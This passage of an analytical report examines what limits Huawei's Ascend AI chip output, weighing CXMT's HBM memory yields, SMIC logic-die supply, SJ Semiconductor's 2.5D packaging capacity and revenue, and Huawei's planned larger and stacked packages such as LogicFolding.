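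Yield is the main difficulty. Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' sources. If each DRAM die covers 110 mm², a wafer holds about 580 dies, enough for 72 stacks of eight. The wafer would provide 18 good stacks at a yield of 25% and 51 at SK Hynix's yield. Matching SK Hynix would nearly triple CXMT's output without processing more wafers.

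The number of wafers is less of a problem in the long run. CXMT already processes more than 250,000 DRAM wafers a month, so 30,000 for HBM would be around a tenth of its capacity. Even at a yield of 25%, 30,000 wafers a month would produce about 6.5 million stacks a year. But CXMT first has to install the extra equipment for HBM, which it had not done when Patel and colleagues wrote. Its plan for "limited production" suggests that it is still well short of 30,000.

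CXMT's memory may also be too slow for the best 950DT, whose four stacks have to deliver 4 TB/s, or 1 TB/s each. Each stack has 1,024 data connections, so each connection has to carry about 7.8 gigabits per second. That is roughly halfway between ordinary HBM3, which reaches 6.4, and HBM3E, which starts at about 9.2. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests, so it may just meet the 950DT's requirement or fall slightly short. If it falls short, Huawei would have to accept lower bandwidth or keep only the fastest stacks.

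### Is the memory shortage partly a packaging problem?

Making an HBM stack involves much of the same work as 2.5D packaging. The manufacturer makes about 3,000 vias in each DRAM die, thins the wafer to about 50 µm and adds microbumps. It then stacks eight or more dies on a base die by thermocompression bonding, fills the gaps with resin and tests the stack.

Errors accumulate as the stack grows. If each layer has a 95.6% chance of being added successfully, 70% of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 58% of twelve-layer stacks. This is one reason to expect the first Chinese-made stacks to have eight layers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will make only the 96 GB version of the 950DT in 2026, a capacity that suits eight-layer stacks.

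Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest HBM makers, stack the memory dies themselves. In China, packaging firms may do part of this work. JCET and Tongfu are reportedly building capacity for it, but neither has published how many stacks it can make, so it's unclear whether they have progressed beyond development. 3DTested also lists XMC as a partner of CXMT. CXMT is setting up its own HBM packaging subsidiaries in Shanghai.

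The only public clue to how much of CXMT's yield loss occurs in stacking is weak. *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gives 30% for the "front end" (DRAM wafer manufacturing) and 70% for the "back end", which includes stacking. The wording is garbled, but the numbers make sense as separate yields, because 30% of 70% is 21%, close to the article's overall yield of 20%.

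If that interpretation is right, stacking is the smaller problem. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only from 21% to 30%, while perfect DRAM dies would raise it to 70%. JCET and Tongfu could then help CXMT handle more wafers, but they could do little about the large share of dies that are faulty before they reach a packaging line.

HBM and 2.5D packaging may also compete for resources, because both need grinding machines, temporary bonding equipment and engineers who can handle very thin silicon. A packaging firm that expands one may have to delay the other. Chinese toolmakers, including Naura and Maxwell, are developing machines specifically for stacking HBM, which should eventually ease this competition.

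### What does the 950PR give up by avoiding HBM?

Huawei's most effective response to the shortage so far has been the 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to LPDDR instead of HBM. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026. At 128 GB each, they would need 96 million GB of memory. If an LPDDR die holds 2 GB and a wafer provides about 800 good dies, this would take about 60,000 wafers a year, or roughly 2% of CXMT's capacity.

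The drawback of the 950PR's memory is its lower bandwidth, 1.6 TB/s against 4 TB/s for the 950DT. How much this matters depends on the task. A language model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called "prefill", and then produces the answer one token at a time, which is called "decode".

Prefill needs relatively little memory bandwidth because the chip can fetch each of the model's weights once and use it for every token in the prompt. The 950's compute dies can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 625 in the time the 950PR takes to fetch one byte from memory. Each one-byte weight is used in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a prompt of a little over 300 tokens is enough to keep the dies busy, and many prompts are far longer.

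During decode, each conversation adds one token at a time, so the 950PR would have to serve more than 300 conversations together to make equally good use of each weight. It would also have to read each conversation's stored record separately, and those records can become very large. If bandwidth is the limit, a 950PR produces tokens at 40% of the speed of a 950DT.

Huawei therefore markets the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decode. This partly answers Patel and colleagues' 2025 objection that LPDDR was unsuitable for running leading models at scale and for modern reinforcement learning, a training method that requires a model to generate a lot of text. The objection still applies to decode but is much weaker for prefill, and Nvidia sells a chip, the RTX Pro 6000, with nearly the same combination of computing power and bandwidth as the 950PR.

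A data centre that ran only on 950PRs would answer slowly, so Huawei still needs HBM for a large part of its output. Chinese memory makers are also considering large quantities of DDR5, the memory in ordinary computers and servers, in place of HBM, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. But the memory specifications Huawei has published for its Ascends through 2029 don't suggest that it plans to rely on slower memory for long, according to Epoch AI. The 970, due in late 2028, is supposed to have a bandwidth of 14.4 TB/s, nine times that of the 950PR.

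## Does packaging, logic or memory limit Ascend output?

Memory probably limits the number of Ascends that use HBM, and logic dies may limit the rest. About half of the Ascends that Huawei planned for 2026 seem to need no HBM, so no single shortage explains total output. Packaging lines appear to have had spare capacity in the first half of 2026, though they may have been the main limit in 2024. Packaging yield matters every year, because the memory in a failed package is usually lost too.

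### How to find the limiting input

A simple formula compares the three supplies:

Finished units = packaging yield × the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per package), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) and packaging starts

Suppose Huawei has 2 million logic dies, 6 million HBM stacks and enough packaging capacity to start 1.2 million 910Cs. The dies are enough for 1 million packages, but the stacks for only 750,000. At a yield of 80%, Huawei finishes 600,000 chips. More dies or packaging machines would not raise output, but another 800,000 stacks would add 80,000 chips.

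The formula is harder to apply when Huawei makes several products at once. If the 950's compute dies are scarce, extra HBM lets Huawei build a 950DT instead of a 950PR, which gives it a better chip but not an additional one.

Packaging starts are the least certain term, because past shipments give only a minimum for the capacity of Chinese lines.

### What do the two main models assume?

The most detailed public estimates come from Patel and colleagues (September 2025) and Epoch AI (2026). They agree for 2025 but seem to differ widely for 2026.

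| | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends in 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| Ascends in 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 without more foreign HBM | 1.5 million |
| HBM stacks per chip | 8 in a 910C | 8 in a 910C, 4 in a 950DT, none in a 950PR |
| Foreign HBM stockpile | Runs out by the end of 2025 | Runs out in 2026 |
| Packaging | Yield lower than TSMC's | Yield of 80% |

Most of the difference comes from chips that Patel and his co-authors left out. Epoch AI counts 750,000 950PRs, whose memory Patel's team considered unsuitable for serving leading models at scale. It also counts 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or previously smuggled HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM. That leaves 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, close to the lower end of the earlier forecast.

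This agreement is partly a coincidence. Patel and colleagues divided CXMT's forecast 2 million stacks by the eight in a 910C. At four stacks per chip and a yield of 80%, those stacks would be enough for 400,000 950DTs. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000, combined with its assumptions about Huawei's share, implies that CXMT would make only about 1.4 million stacks. Epoch AI's implied figure for Chinese memory output is therefore about 30% lower, but the chip totals are similar because the two models assume different numbers of stacks per chip.

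Patel and colleagues are also inconsistent about when the memory shortage began. They write that Huawei could easily have made more than 805,000 Ascends in 2025 if it had had enough HBM, but also that HBM would become the bottleneck only at the end of that year. They estimate that with unlimited memory Huawei would have made 1.175 million in 2025. They also expected SMIC to produce enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. The output estimate is about a fifth lower than that total, a gap that a packaging yield of 80% would account for.

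Neither model really tests packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support, and packaging affects the total only through its yield. Patel's analysis also includes packaging as a yield. Their agreement that HBM is the bottleneck is therefore good evidence that HBM is scarce, but weak evidence about whether the packaging lines could have handled more chips.

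China's requests in the 2025 trade talks provide some evidence from outside the models. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. They take this as a sign that Beijing also saw memory as the main problem. It may be, but negotiators also ask for what they think they can get, and the US would have been much less likely to give way on TSMC.

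### Do reported shipments match?

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. Neither total is a count of finished chips, and both may depend on the same plans, because Epoch AI took half of its total, the 750,000 950PRs, from a news report about Huawei's plans.

Huawei's later statements concern demand and market share. In September it admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand, Peddie reported. A few weeks later, chairman Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is weak evidence of high volume because Nvidia was losing ground there anyway. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance.

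News about CXMT's slow progress suggests output may be lower than 1.5 million. If no Chinese HBM reached finished chips in 2026 and nothing replaced it, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 1.26 million. A range of 1.2 to 1.5 million seems reasonable if Huawei met its target for the 950PR.

Chip count is also a poor measure of usefulness. Epoch AI calculates that 1.5 million Ascends have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026. The 950PRs make up half of these Ascends but provide only 31% of their combined memory bandwidth. A shortage of HBM therefore reduces Huawei's total bandwidth much more than its chip count.

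### Which input was shortest each year?

The table shows how many working Ascends each supply could have supported by itself, assuming an 80% packaging yield. It combines estimates from several sources, so the ranges are rough.

| Year | Logic dies | Memory | Interposer wafers needed per month | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 to 2.3 million | 0.6 to 1.2 million | 1,700 to 2,500 | 507,000 |
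| 2025 | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 0.7 to 1.2 million | 4,700 | About 800,000 |
| 2026 | 1.0 to 1.8 million | 0.3 to 0.75 million with HBM; no HBM limit on the 950PR | 4,500 to 8,400 | 1.2 to 1.5 million |

In 2024, Huawei shipped fewer chips than either its dies or its memory seem to have allowed. The logic range assumes that all 2.9 million TSMC dies were available. The memory range assumes that Huawei got 80 to 100% of the roughly 6 million stacks that reached China before the final rush in December. At most half of the year's Ascends were 910Cs.

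Packaging is a plausible explanation for the gap. SJ Semiconductor began substantial 2.5D sales only in 2023, and its multi-die revenue nearly tripled in 2024. But some of the dies and memory probably arrived too late to use that year, and Huawei may have used some of the memory earlier. Huawei may also have had fewer orders because Chinese customers could still buy Nvidia's H20. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

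In 2025, logic wasn't the tightest limit, even using JP Morgan's low estimate of SMIC's output. The range in the table includes the 1.175 million that Patel's team calculated with a different method.

Memory is the most likely limit, but Huawei's remaining stock weakens the case. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still had 2.8 million memory stacks at the end of the year, enough for four or five months at the 2025 rate. Some would already have been on packaging lines, and Huawei may have been saving the rest because it had no legal way to replace them. But the packaging lines may also have been unable to use the memory any faster.

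The 910Cs produced in 2026 have to use dies that already existed or that SMIC made to the old design. The TSMC stock and JP Morgan's estimate of SMIC's 2025 output add up to about 3.5 million dies. Huawei's 2024 and 2025 chips, plus the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, require about 3.6 million. These totals are close enough to suggest that nearly all of SMIC's new Ascend wafers could go to the 950.

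HBM supply limits output of the 910C and the 950DT. If the 950PR uses slower memory instead, something else must limit its output. That could be the supply of SMIC's dies, the supply of the slower memory, packaging or demand.

The 2026 figure in the last row depends heavily on whether the 950PR needs an interposer. If it doesn't, Ascends used slightly fewer interposer wafers in 2026 than in 2025, even though Huawei made many more chips. The higher figure assumes each 950PR has an interposer as large as the 950DT's.

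### The case that SMIC limits output first

Several analysts and officials think the supply of SMIC's wafers limits Ascend output more than memory does. They base this on low estimates of SMIC's advanced output, the number of chip designers competing for it, and the US government's 2025 estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends. SJ Semiconductor also lists limited capacity for advanced chips, but not HBM, among the factors that could reduce demand for its packaging.

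For the 950PR, these analysts are probably right. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, counting both the 950PR and the 950DT. To finish that many at a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would need compute dies for about 1.34 million, and the plausible supply is enough for 0.7 to 1.7 million. If supply is near the bottom of that range, Huawei could finish only about 560,000 Ascend 950s and would miss its target for the 950PR even if it made no 950DTs.

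Patel and colleagues reply that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. That is optimistic but not absurd. They put that capacity at 60,000 wafers a month. Making a million working 910C dies a year, which are large, would take about 10% of it if 18% of dies work, and 5% if 35% do. The share would be three times as high if SMIC processes only 20,000 advanced wafers a month.

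A better argument is that Huawei can choose to make fewer phone processors. Other Chinese phone makers still get their processors from TSMC, so Patel and colleagues see little strategic reason for China to use SMIC's wafers for phones. If Huawei's phones use about 7,800 wafers a month, half of them could provide dies for roughly 1.2 million Ascend 950s a year. This assumes that SMIC can make both chips on the same production lines.

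Huawei would lose a lot of phone sales by making the switch, which would take about eight months to produce any accelerators. But because Huawei has this option, the shortage of logic dies is partly a result of its own priorities. It has no comparable reserve of HBM.

### Is the shortage moving to packaging?

The main evidence offered that packaging is becoming the bottleneck is JCET's $1.1 billion expansion, which Li took as a sign of the shift. But a company may expand before existing lines are full, either to win customers from SJ Semiconductor or because a local government offers cheap land.

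Better evidence would be how many wafers the lines can process, how many they actually process and how long customers wait. The few such figures suggest that packaging limits output less than logic does. JCET used a smaller share of its capacity than SMIC did, although these company-wide averages could hide a full 2.5D line.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as packaging. Li lists HBM among the reasons for the new investment, and stacking memory dies is a kind of packaging. Someone who defines packaging this way can call it the bottleneck and mean much the same shortage that Patel and Epoch AI describe. But that shortage doesn't imply a shortage of lines for joining finished stacks to logic dies.

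Testing is harder to assess because the number of suitable testers in China isn't public. SJ Semiconductor reports that packages with many layers of logic and memory warp badly and produce intense heat during tests, and that it has had to develop its own methods and equipment. A shortage of testers could delay finished packages even while other machines stood idle.

Filling SJ Semiconductor's main project with Ascend chips would take 15 to 25 million HBM stacks a year, more than the 13 million in China's entire stockpile of foreign HBM. The project will add capacity for 16,000 wafers a month. On the interposer sizes assumed earlier, each wafer holds either 16 two-module 910Cs, which need 128 stacks, or 20 950DTs, which need 80. CXMT's forecast HBM output for 2026 would keep the new lines full for only a month or two.

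Even a quarter of the project's capacity would be enough for about 4 million stacks a year. As long as memory is this scarce, 2.5D packaging capacity is unlikely to stop Huawei from using the memory it has.

### What do SJ Semiconductor's 2026 results show?

SJ Semiconductor probably packages most Ascends. If packaging had been the main limit on output, the company's revenue would probably have risen quickly as new machines came into use. Its multi-die revenue rose by only RMB 46 million, or 2.6%, to about RMB 1.83 billion in the first half of 2026, and had been about RMB 1.8 billion in each half of 2025.

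The company expanded throughout this time. Its workforce grew by about an eighth in a year, and the value of its unfinished construction and uninstalled equipment fell by about RMB 800 million in the half-year, mainly because machines entered service. Some of those machines may have been too new to add much revenue, but a company that is turning customers away would normally put new capacity to use quickly.

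The result for 2.5D may be even weaker, because the category also includes stacked phone packages, which were in volume production for at most two months of the first half of 2025 but for all six months of the first half of 2026. If those packages added more than RMB 46 million in revenue, revenue from the rest of the category fell.

Revenue from SJ Semiconductor's other main business, bumping and wafer testing, rose by 13.6%, which the company attributes mainly to demand for high-performance computing. Customers seem to have sent it more logic wafers without buying much more 2.5D packaging.

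There are several possible explanations.

A shortage of HBM fits the evidence well. Huawei was running down its stock of foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects far fewer 910Cs in 2026 than in 2025. The 950DT wasn't due until late 2026. Huawei therefore had fewer HBM packages to order in the first half of the year, even if it had plenty of logic dies.

SJ Semiconductor also reports that "core materials" for multi-die packaging are in tight supply, and these could include HBM. The remark is about the Chinese chip industry as a whole, and elsewhere the company uses the same Chinese word, 物料, for materials that cost more when memory chip prices rise. But SJ Semiconductor doesn't normally buy its customers' memory, so it could equally mean materials it buys itself.

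**Missing substrates or interposers.** A shortage of large substrates would explain why bumping, which needs no substrate, grew faster. Packaging would then have been the limit even though machines were idle. But such a shortage should also have affected the 950PR, which Huawei was already producing in volume.

Huawei could have moved some 2.5D work from SJ Semiconductor to another firm or its own plant while still sending wafers to SJ Semiconductor for bumping. The accounts don't rule this out. But four other AI chip designers were planning to give SJ Semiconductor more work, and there is little evidence that another Chinese line could take over much of Huawei's work.

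A 10% price cut combined with 14% more volume would also produce revenue growth of 2.6%. But if costs stayed the same, a cut of that size would have lowered the company's gross margin by about four percentage points. The margin fell by less than two, and part of that drop came from new equipment and staff. Prices may have fallen a little, but probably not enough to hide rapid volume growth.

If the 950PR doesn't need an interposer for its memory, Huawei could ship many more chips without buying more 2.5D packaging. The new chips would still need bumping and testing, which is where SJ Semiconductor's revenue grew. Such a design would also fit the estimate that Ascends needed about as many interposer wafers in 2026 as in 2025.

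The most likely explanation is a combination of missing HBM and the 950PR's design. Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR to avoid HBM because HBM was scarce. A shortage of substrates may have contributed.

The 950DT should help show whether memory or packaging is the limit. If SJ Semiconductor's multi-die revenue jumps once Huawei has enough HBM to build that chip in volume, SJ's lines probably already had spare capacity. If revenue stays flat while unused HBM accumulates, some step in packaging is the limit.

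### How much memory do failed packages waste?

Even with spare packaging capacity, Huawei would get more chips from a higher packaging yield. Raising the yield from 80% to 95% would produce 19% more working chips from the same memory (0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19). Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes 750,000 Ascends with HBM. At the higher yield, the same HBM stacks would be enough for about 890,000. The extra 140,000 chips are more than half the number Epoch AI expects to be made with Chinese HBM.

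At an 80% packaging yield, the failed packages contain about 1.2 million memory stacks. Epoch AI values smuggled memory at $15 per gigabyte, which it calls very conservative. At that price, the stacks are worth about $320 million, nearly three times SJ Semiconductor's annualized research spending in early 2026. Huawei could afford to pay a packaging firm much more for a better yield.

The assembler can also save memory by catching failures earlier, even if the total number of failures stays the same. Suppose 20 of every 100 packages fail, and tests find ten of them before the HBM goes in. Only 90 packages then receive memory, and 80 of them work. This raises the yield on memory from 80% to 89%, so the same number of stacks provides 11% more working chips. Huawei's gain depends on the order of assembly.

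A higher packaging yield also saves logic dies, so it helps the 950PR too, though probably less, because a package with no HBM has fewer joints that can fail. But new packaging lines with the same yield would not increase output while the supply of dies or memory limits it.

### Do rivals take Huawei's packaging capacity?

Huawei's rivals compete with it for packaging, logic and memory. Deng reports that Huawei and Cambricon are expected to gain the most from Nvidia's decline in China. Epoch AI says Biren, Baidu and Alibaba will also want Chinese HBM.

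At an 80% yield, Cambricon's target of 500,000 accelerators in 2026 would take about 1,600 interposer wafers a month if each chip has a 1,400 mm² interposer, or 3,700 if each has a 2,500 mm² one. It isn't known which packaging lines Cambricon uses. If it uses the same ones as Huawei, the two companies would together need roughly 6,100 to 8,200 wafers a month from them, assuming the 950PR needs no interposer. That is well above what Ascend used in 2025, but only about half of what SJ Semiconductor's main project will add.

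Rivals could therefore cause delays until the project is complete, especially if several start production at the same time. Huawei is in a good position to have its orders filled first, since it is very likely SJ Semiconductor's largest customer. But because SJ Semiconductor depends so heavily on Huawei, it also has a reason to reserve some capacity for other customers.

Competition for memory is a more serious problem for Huawei than competition for packaging. Packaging firms can buy more machines when demand rises, but Chinese HBM output won't rise as quickly. If a rival gets 400,000 stacks that would otherwise have gone to Huawei, Huawei can make about 80,000 fewer 950DTs, however much packaging capacity it has.

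## Could larger or stacked Ascend packages make packaging the limit?

Packaging could start to limit Ascend output in about 2028, if Chinese HBM production grows as fast as forecast and packaging firms are slow to learn to make packages larger than three reticles. Huawei plans to double computing power with each new Ascend, but its manufacturing process is hardly improving, so it will probably need more silicon in each package. It also plans to stack logic dies, which it has already done in a phone processor, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this in an Ascend until 2030.

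### Why does the roadmap lean on packaging?

Huawei aims to release a new Ascend generation every year and double the computing power each time, according to Xu's keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). In September 2026 Huawei brought the next generation forward, so the 960DT should now be ready three quarters early and the 960PR one quarter early. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) also reported these dates. The memory figures in the table come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* and predate the split of the 960 into two versions.

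| Chip | Planned date | 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 trillion | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960 | DT early 2027, PR third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 trillion | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | 4,000 trillion | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | Double the 970 | Not published | Not published |

The 960's memory may have shrunk since then. Huawei's new system of 4,096 chips has up to 1 PB of HBM, or about 244 GB per chip. Either Huawei rounded the total down or the chip has less than 288 GB.

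SMIC's process improvements can't provide most of the planned gain in computing power. Epoch AI says the 950 and 960 both use the N+3 process, and expects the 970 to use N+4, which fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. If everything else stayed the same, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much compute silicon as the 950 to deliver four times the computing power (4 ÷ 1.2). Epoch AI therefore calls Huawei's plan "largely a packaging roadmap".

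That is probably right, but the calculation may overstate how much silicon Huawei needs. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with a single 814 mm² die, twice the 950's rate with about the same area. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per mm², fewer than the 113 million Epoch AI gives for N+3. Huawei could therefore get part of the way to doubling performance through better circuit design or a higher clock speed. Those changes alone wouldn't match the H100, because TSMC's transistors use less power.

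### What does the four-die patent show?

Huawei has filed a patent for a processor with four compute dies. According to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Quad-Chiplet 910D Reportedly Takes Shape with Advanced Packaging to Challenge NVIDIA* (2025), which draws on Tom's Hardware, the dies seem to be connected by something like silicon bridges rather than a full interposer. That would resemble TSMC's CoWoS-L or Intel's EMIB.

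Tom's Hardware linked the patent to a rumoured chip, the Ascend 910D, and estimated the chip's size. Four dies as large as the 910B's would cover 2,660 mm², and 16 HBM stacks of about 85 mm² each would add 1,360 mm². The total of 4,020 mm² is the area of nearly five reticles, not counting gaps between the dies.

The patent is evidence that Huawei's engineers had worked on connecting four dies, but not that anyone in China can build the package or that Huawei intends to sell it. Companies patent many designs they never use. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so the design may be older than the news reports.

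The link to the 910D is a guess. Huawei reportedly asked Chinese companies to test such a chip in spring 2025, but Xu's roadmap that September went straight from the 910C to the 950. Huawei may have dropped the 910D because each one would have used as many HBM stacks as two 910Cs.

The idea suits the 960 better. If each HBM stack takes up 110 mm², four of the 950's smaller compute dies and eight stacks would cover only about 2,500 mm².

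### How large would the packages be?

Huawei could meet the 960's memory targets with eight 36 GB stacks at 1.2 TB/s each, or with twelve 24 GB stacks at 0.8 TB/s each, which is about the speed of ordinary HBM3. The twelve-stack option would be easier for CXMT to supply but would make the package larger. For the 970, twelve 24 GB stacks at 1.2 TB/s each would provide exactly 288 GB and 14.4 TB/s. Eight stacks would be enough if Huawei could get faster memory, and Epoch AI thinks the 970's memory will fall between HBM3E and HBM4.

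The table assumes that Huawei gets all its gains from more silicon or a denser process, keeps its compute dies at about 400 mm² and puts everything on one interposer. It also assumes that the input/output dies and gaps in the 960 and 970 take up twice the space they do in the 950DT. The lower number of packages per wafer comes from the formula used earlier, and the higher one from fitting square interposers onto the wafer as tightly as possible.

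| | 950DT | 960 | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute silicon | 800 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 2,700 mm² |
| HBM stacks | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Interposer | 2,000 mm² (2.3 reticles) | 4,000 mm² (4.7 reticles) | 5,500 mm² (6.4 reticles) |
| Packages per wafer | 20 to 26 | 7 to 12 | 3 to 7 |
| Dies and stacks to place | 8 | 16 | 23 |
| Working packages if 98% of placements succeed | 85% | 72% | 63% |
| Working packages if 99.5% succeed | 96% | 92% | 89% |

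These are rough upper estimates, since a better compute die would shrink both of the later packages. But the estimates show why a packaging line that handles the 950DT well could struggle with the 970, even if its error rate per die doesn't rise.

A single package for the Ascend 960 would be larger than any that Chinese firms are known to make in volume. SJ Semiconductor's silicon interposers reach about three reticles, and its six-reticle process with silicon bridges isn't ready for large orders. The 970 in the table would slightly exceed six reticles. TSMC plans to go from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028, according to Epoch AI.

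If the 960DT is ready in early 2027, Huawei must have settled on its package well before SJ Semiconductor's bridge process could enter volume production. The package may therefore be smaller than 4,000 mm², or Huawei may have found another supplier.

Huawei could also build the 960 from two modules, as it probably did with the 910C. Each module would hold two compute dies and four HBM stacks, much like a 950DT, and would fit within three reticles. But the link between the modules would be slow, as in the 910C, and the substrate would have to be larger. Two square modules of 2,000 mm² are 89 mm wide side by side, while the substrates SJ Semiconductor uses for its largest modules are roughly 75 mm wide.

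### What is LogicFolding?

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to put more logic above the same area of interposer. Designers split a circuit between two dies and join the dies face to face by hybrid bonding, so that a signal can travel a few micrometres vertically instead of much farther across one die. *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems* (He, 2026), by the head of Huawei's chip business, argues that chip designers should aim to shorten signal delays now that shrinking transistors has become so difficult.

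The two dies need a very large number of connections. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* reports that the copper contacts must be less than 2 µm apart and line up to within 0.5 µm. Their spacing must also be less than three times the wire spacing in the die's top metal layer.

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor Huawei launched in October 2026. Its contacts are 1.5 µm apart and its top wires 0.72 µm apart, a ratio of about 2.1, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. Huawei says the chip has more than 50 million of these contacts, which is plausible because about 54 million would fit on a die of its size.

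SJ Semiconductor's hybrid bonding has been validated only for contacts "10 µm apart or closer". The same area fits 44 times as many contacts at 1.5 µm as at 10 µm. The company may be able to place contacts much closer together than 10 µm, but it isn't an obvious candidate for bonding the phone chip. A foundry might be better suited, because this work resembles chipmaking more than package assembly.

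### Does the phone chip deliver the promised gains?

He reported 55% more transistors per unit of area and a 41% gain in power efficiency. Epoch AI also reports a 13% higher peak clock speed, but notes that the chip doesn't achieve the power saving and the higher speed together. Huawei measured the saving with the new chip running at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the older chip at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. Power rises roughly with clock speed and with the square of the voltage, so the lower settings alone would cut power by about 39%. Folding may let the new chip do the same work at those settings, but changes to its design could also have helped.

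Huawei's figures for the finished phone are similar, with 53.5% higher density and a 12.7% higher clock speed. Both sets of figures come from Huawei, so they confirm only that the company met its own targets.

Independent teardowns confirm the structure. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) published images of two equal dies of about 121 mm² each. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes how the processor's main blocks span both dies. In the fastest core, for example, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die, with their caches directly below.

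The lower die contains mostly cache and input/output circuits, so Downing (2026) asked in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* how much logic Huawei had really stacked. Putting cache under a processor shortens its wires, but an Ascend accelerator needs far more arithmetic circuits in both layers to double its computing power. The phone chip is good evidence that Huawei can bond two dies very densely, but much weaker evidence that it can stack two layers of hot, heavily used logic.

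Huawei's density figure counts the transistors in both layers but only the area of one. techsoda, in *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, relays SemiAnalysis' point that AMD's MI450X would reach 460 million transistors per mm² on this measure, nearly twice the Kirin's 238 million. Averaged over both layers, the Kirin has only 119 million per mm², compared with 155 million in the older, single-layer chip, so folding saves space in the package but uses more silicon. The density per layer is lower partly because SMIC seems to make the lower die on its older N+2 process.

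### Why is stacking harder in an accelerator?

No Ascend will use LogicFolding until the 990 in 2030, according to Epoch AI. Yield is one reason to wait. At the defect density assumed earlier, 70% of phone dies would work, but only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would. If two whole wafers were bonded without selecting the good dies, about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with 1 to 2% of stacks of 800 mm² dies and about 12% of stacks of the 950's 400 mm² dies.

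Huawei could improve on this by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, or by switching off faulty cores. But bonding dies one at a time is slower, and it's harder to align each one to within half a micrometre. An online analyst cited by IT之家 thinks even the phone chip may have a yield problem, because Huawei uses it only in its most expensive Mate 90 models.

Heat is also a far bigger problem than in the phone chip, which uses perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.08 watts per mm² of its footprint. An accelerator card with a 950PR uses up to 600 watts, according to the *Ascend 910* page. If the compute dies use 500 of those, they produce about 0.6 watts per mm², and stacking two such layers would double that. Heat from the lower layer would also have to pass through the upper one to reach the heat sink. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026) also raises the problem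 of heat, and questions whether Huawei has good enough design software.

Power has to travel the other way, through the lower die. Bùi reports that the Kirin has about 80,000 through-silicon vias for power and signals, and that the space around them takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area. An accelerator needs roughly seven times as much current per mm². If that space had to grow in proportion, it would take up more than half of the usable area. Huawei would need better vias or a design that uses much less power.

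Ascend may use simpler stacking sooner. IT Home's account of He's paper lists stacking with microbumps and ordinary hybrid bonding among the techniques for Ascends before 2030, but Epoch AI says none of those chips will be stacked. SJ Semiconductor already makes microbump stacks in volume, so Huawei could, for example, put a cache die under each compute die to save some interposer space.

Once Huawei can fold large dies, it may need smaller interposers for the same computing power. It also hopes to place memory directly above or below the logic, which would reduce the need to put HBM around the edges. TrendForce reports that Huawei expects to stack three or more layers of working circuits over the next decade. The difficult step would then be bonding rather than making large interposers, and the leading packaging firms of 2026 might not do the bonding.

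### Could glass help?

Glass is another material for large packages. It stays flat, and its makers can choose a composition that expands about as much as silicon when heated. Manufacturers can also process it in large rectangular panels. A typical 510 by 515 mm panel could hold 49 interposers of six reticles each, compared with seven or eight on a round wafer. But glass cracks easily, conducts heat poorly and requires a new way of making vias.

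Interest in glass substrates has grown in China since Huawei published its stacking plans, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Tau Law shifts AI chip race to glass substrates, advanced packaging* (2026). JCET is working on glass substrates, and Xinde has designed a glass interposer as a research sample. Neither is known to make accelerator packages from glass in volume, so glass is unlikely to affect the Ascend 960, and probably not the 970.

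### What if memory supply catches up?

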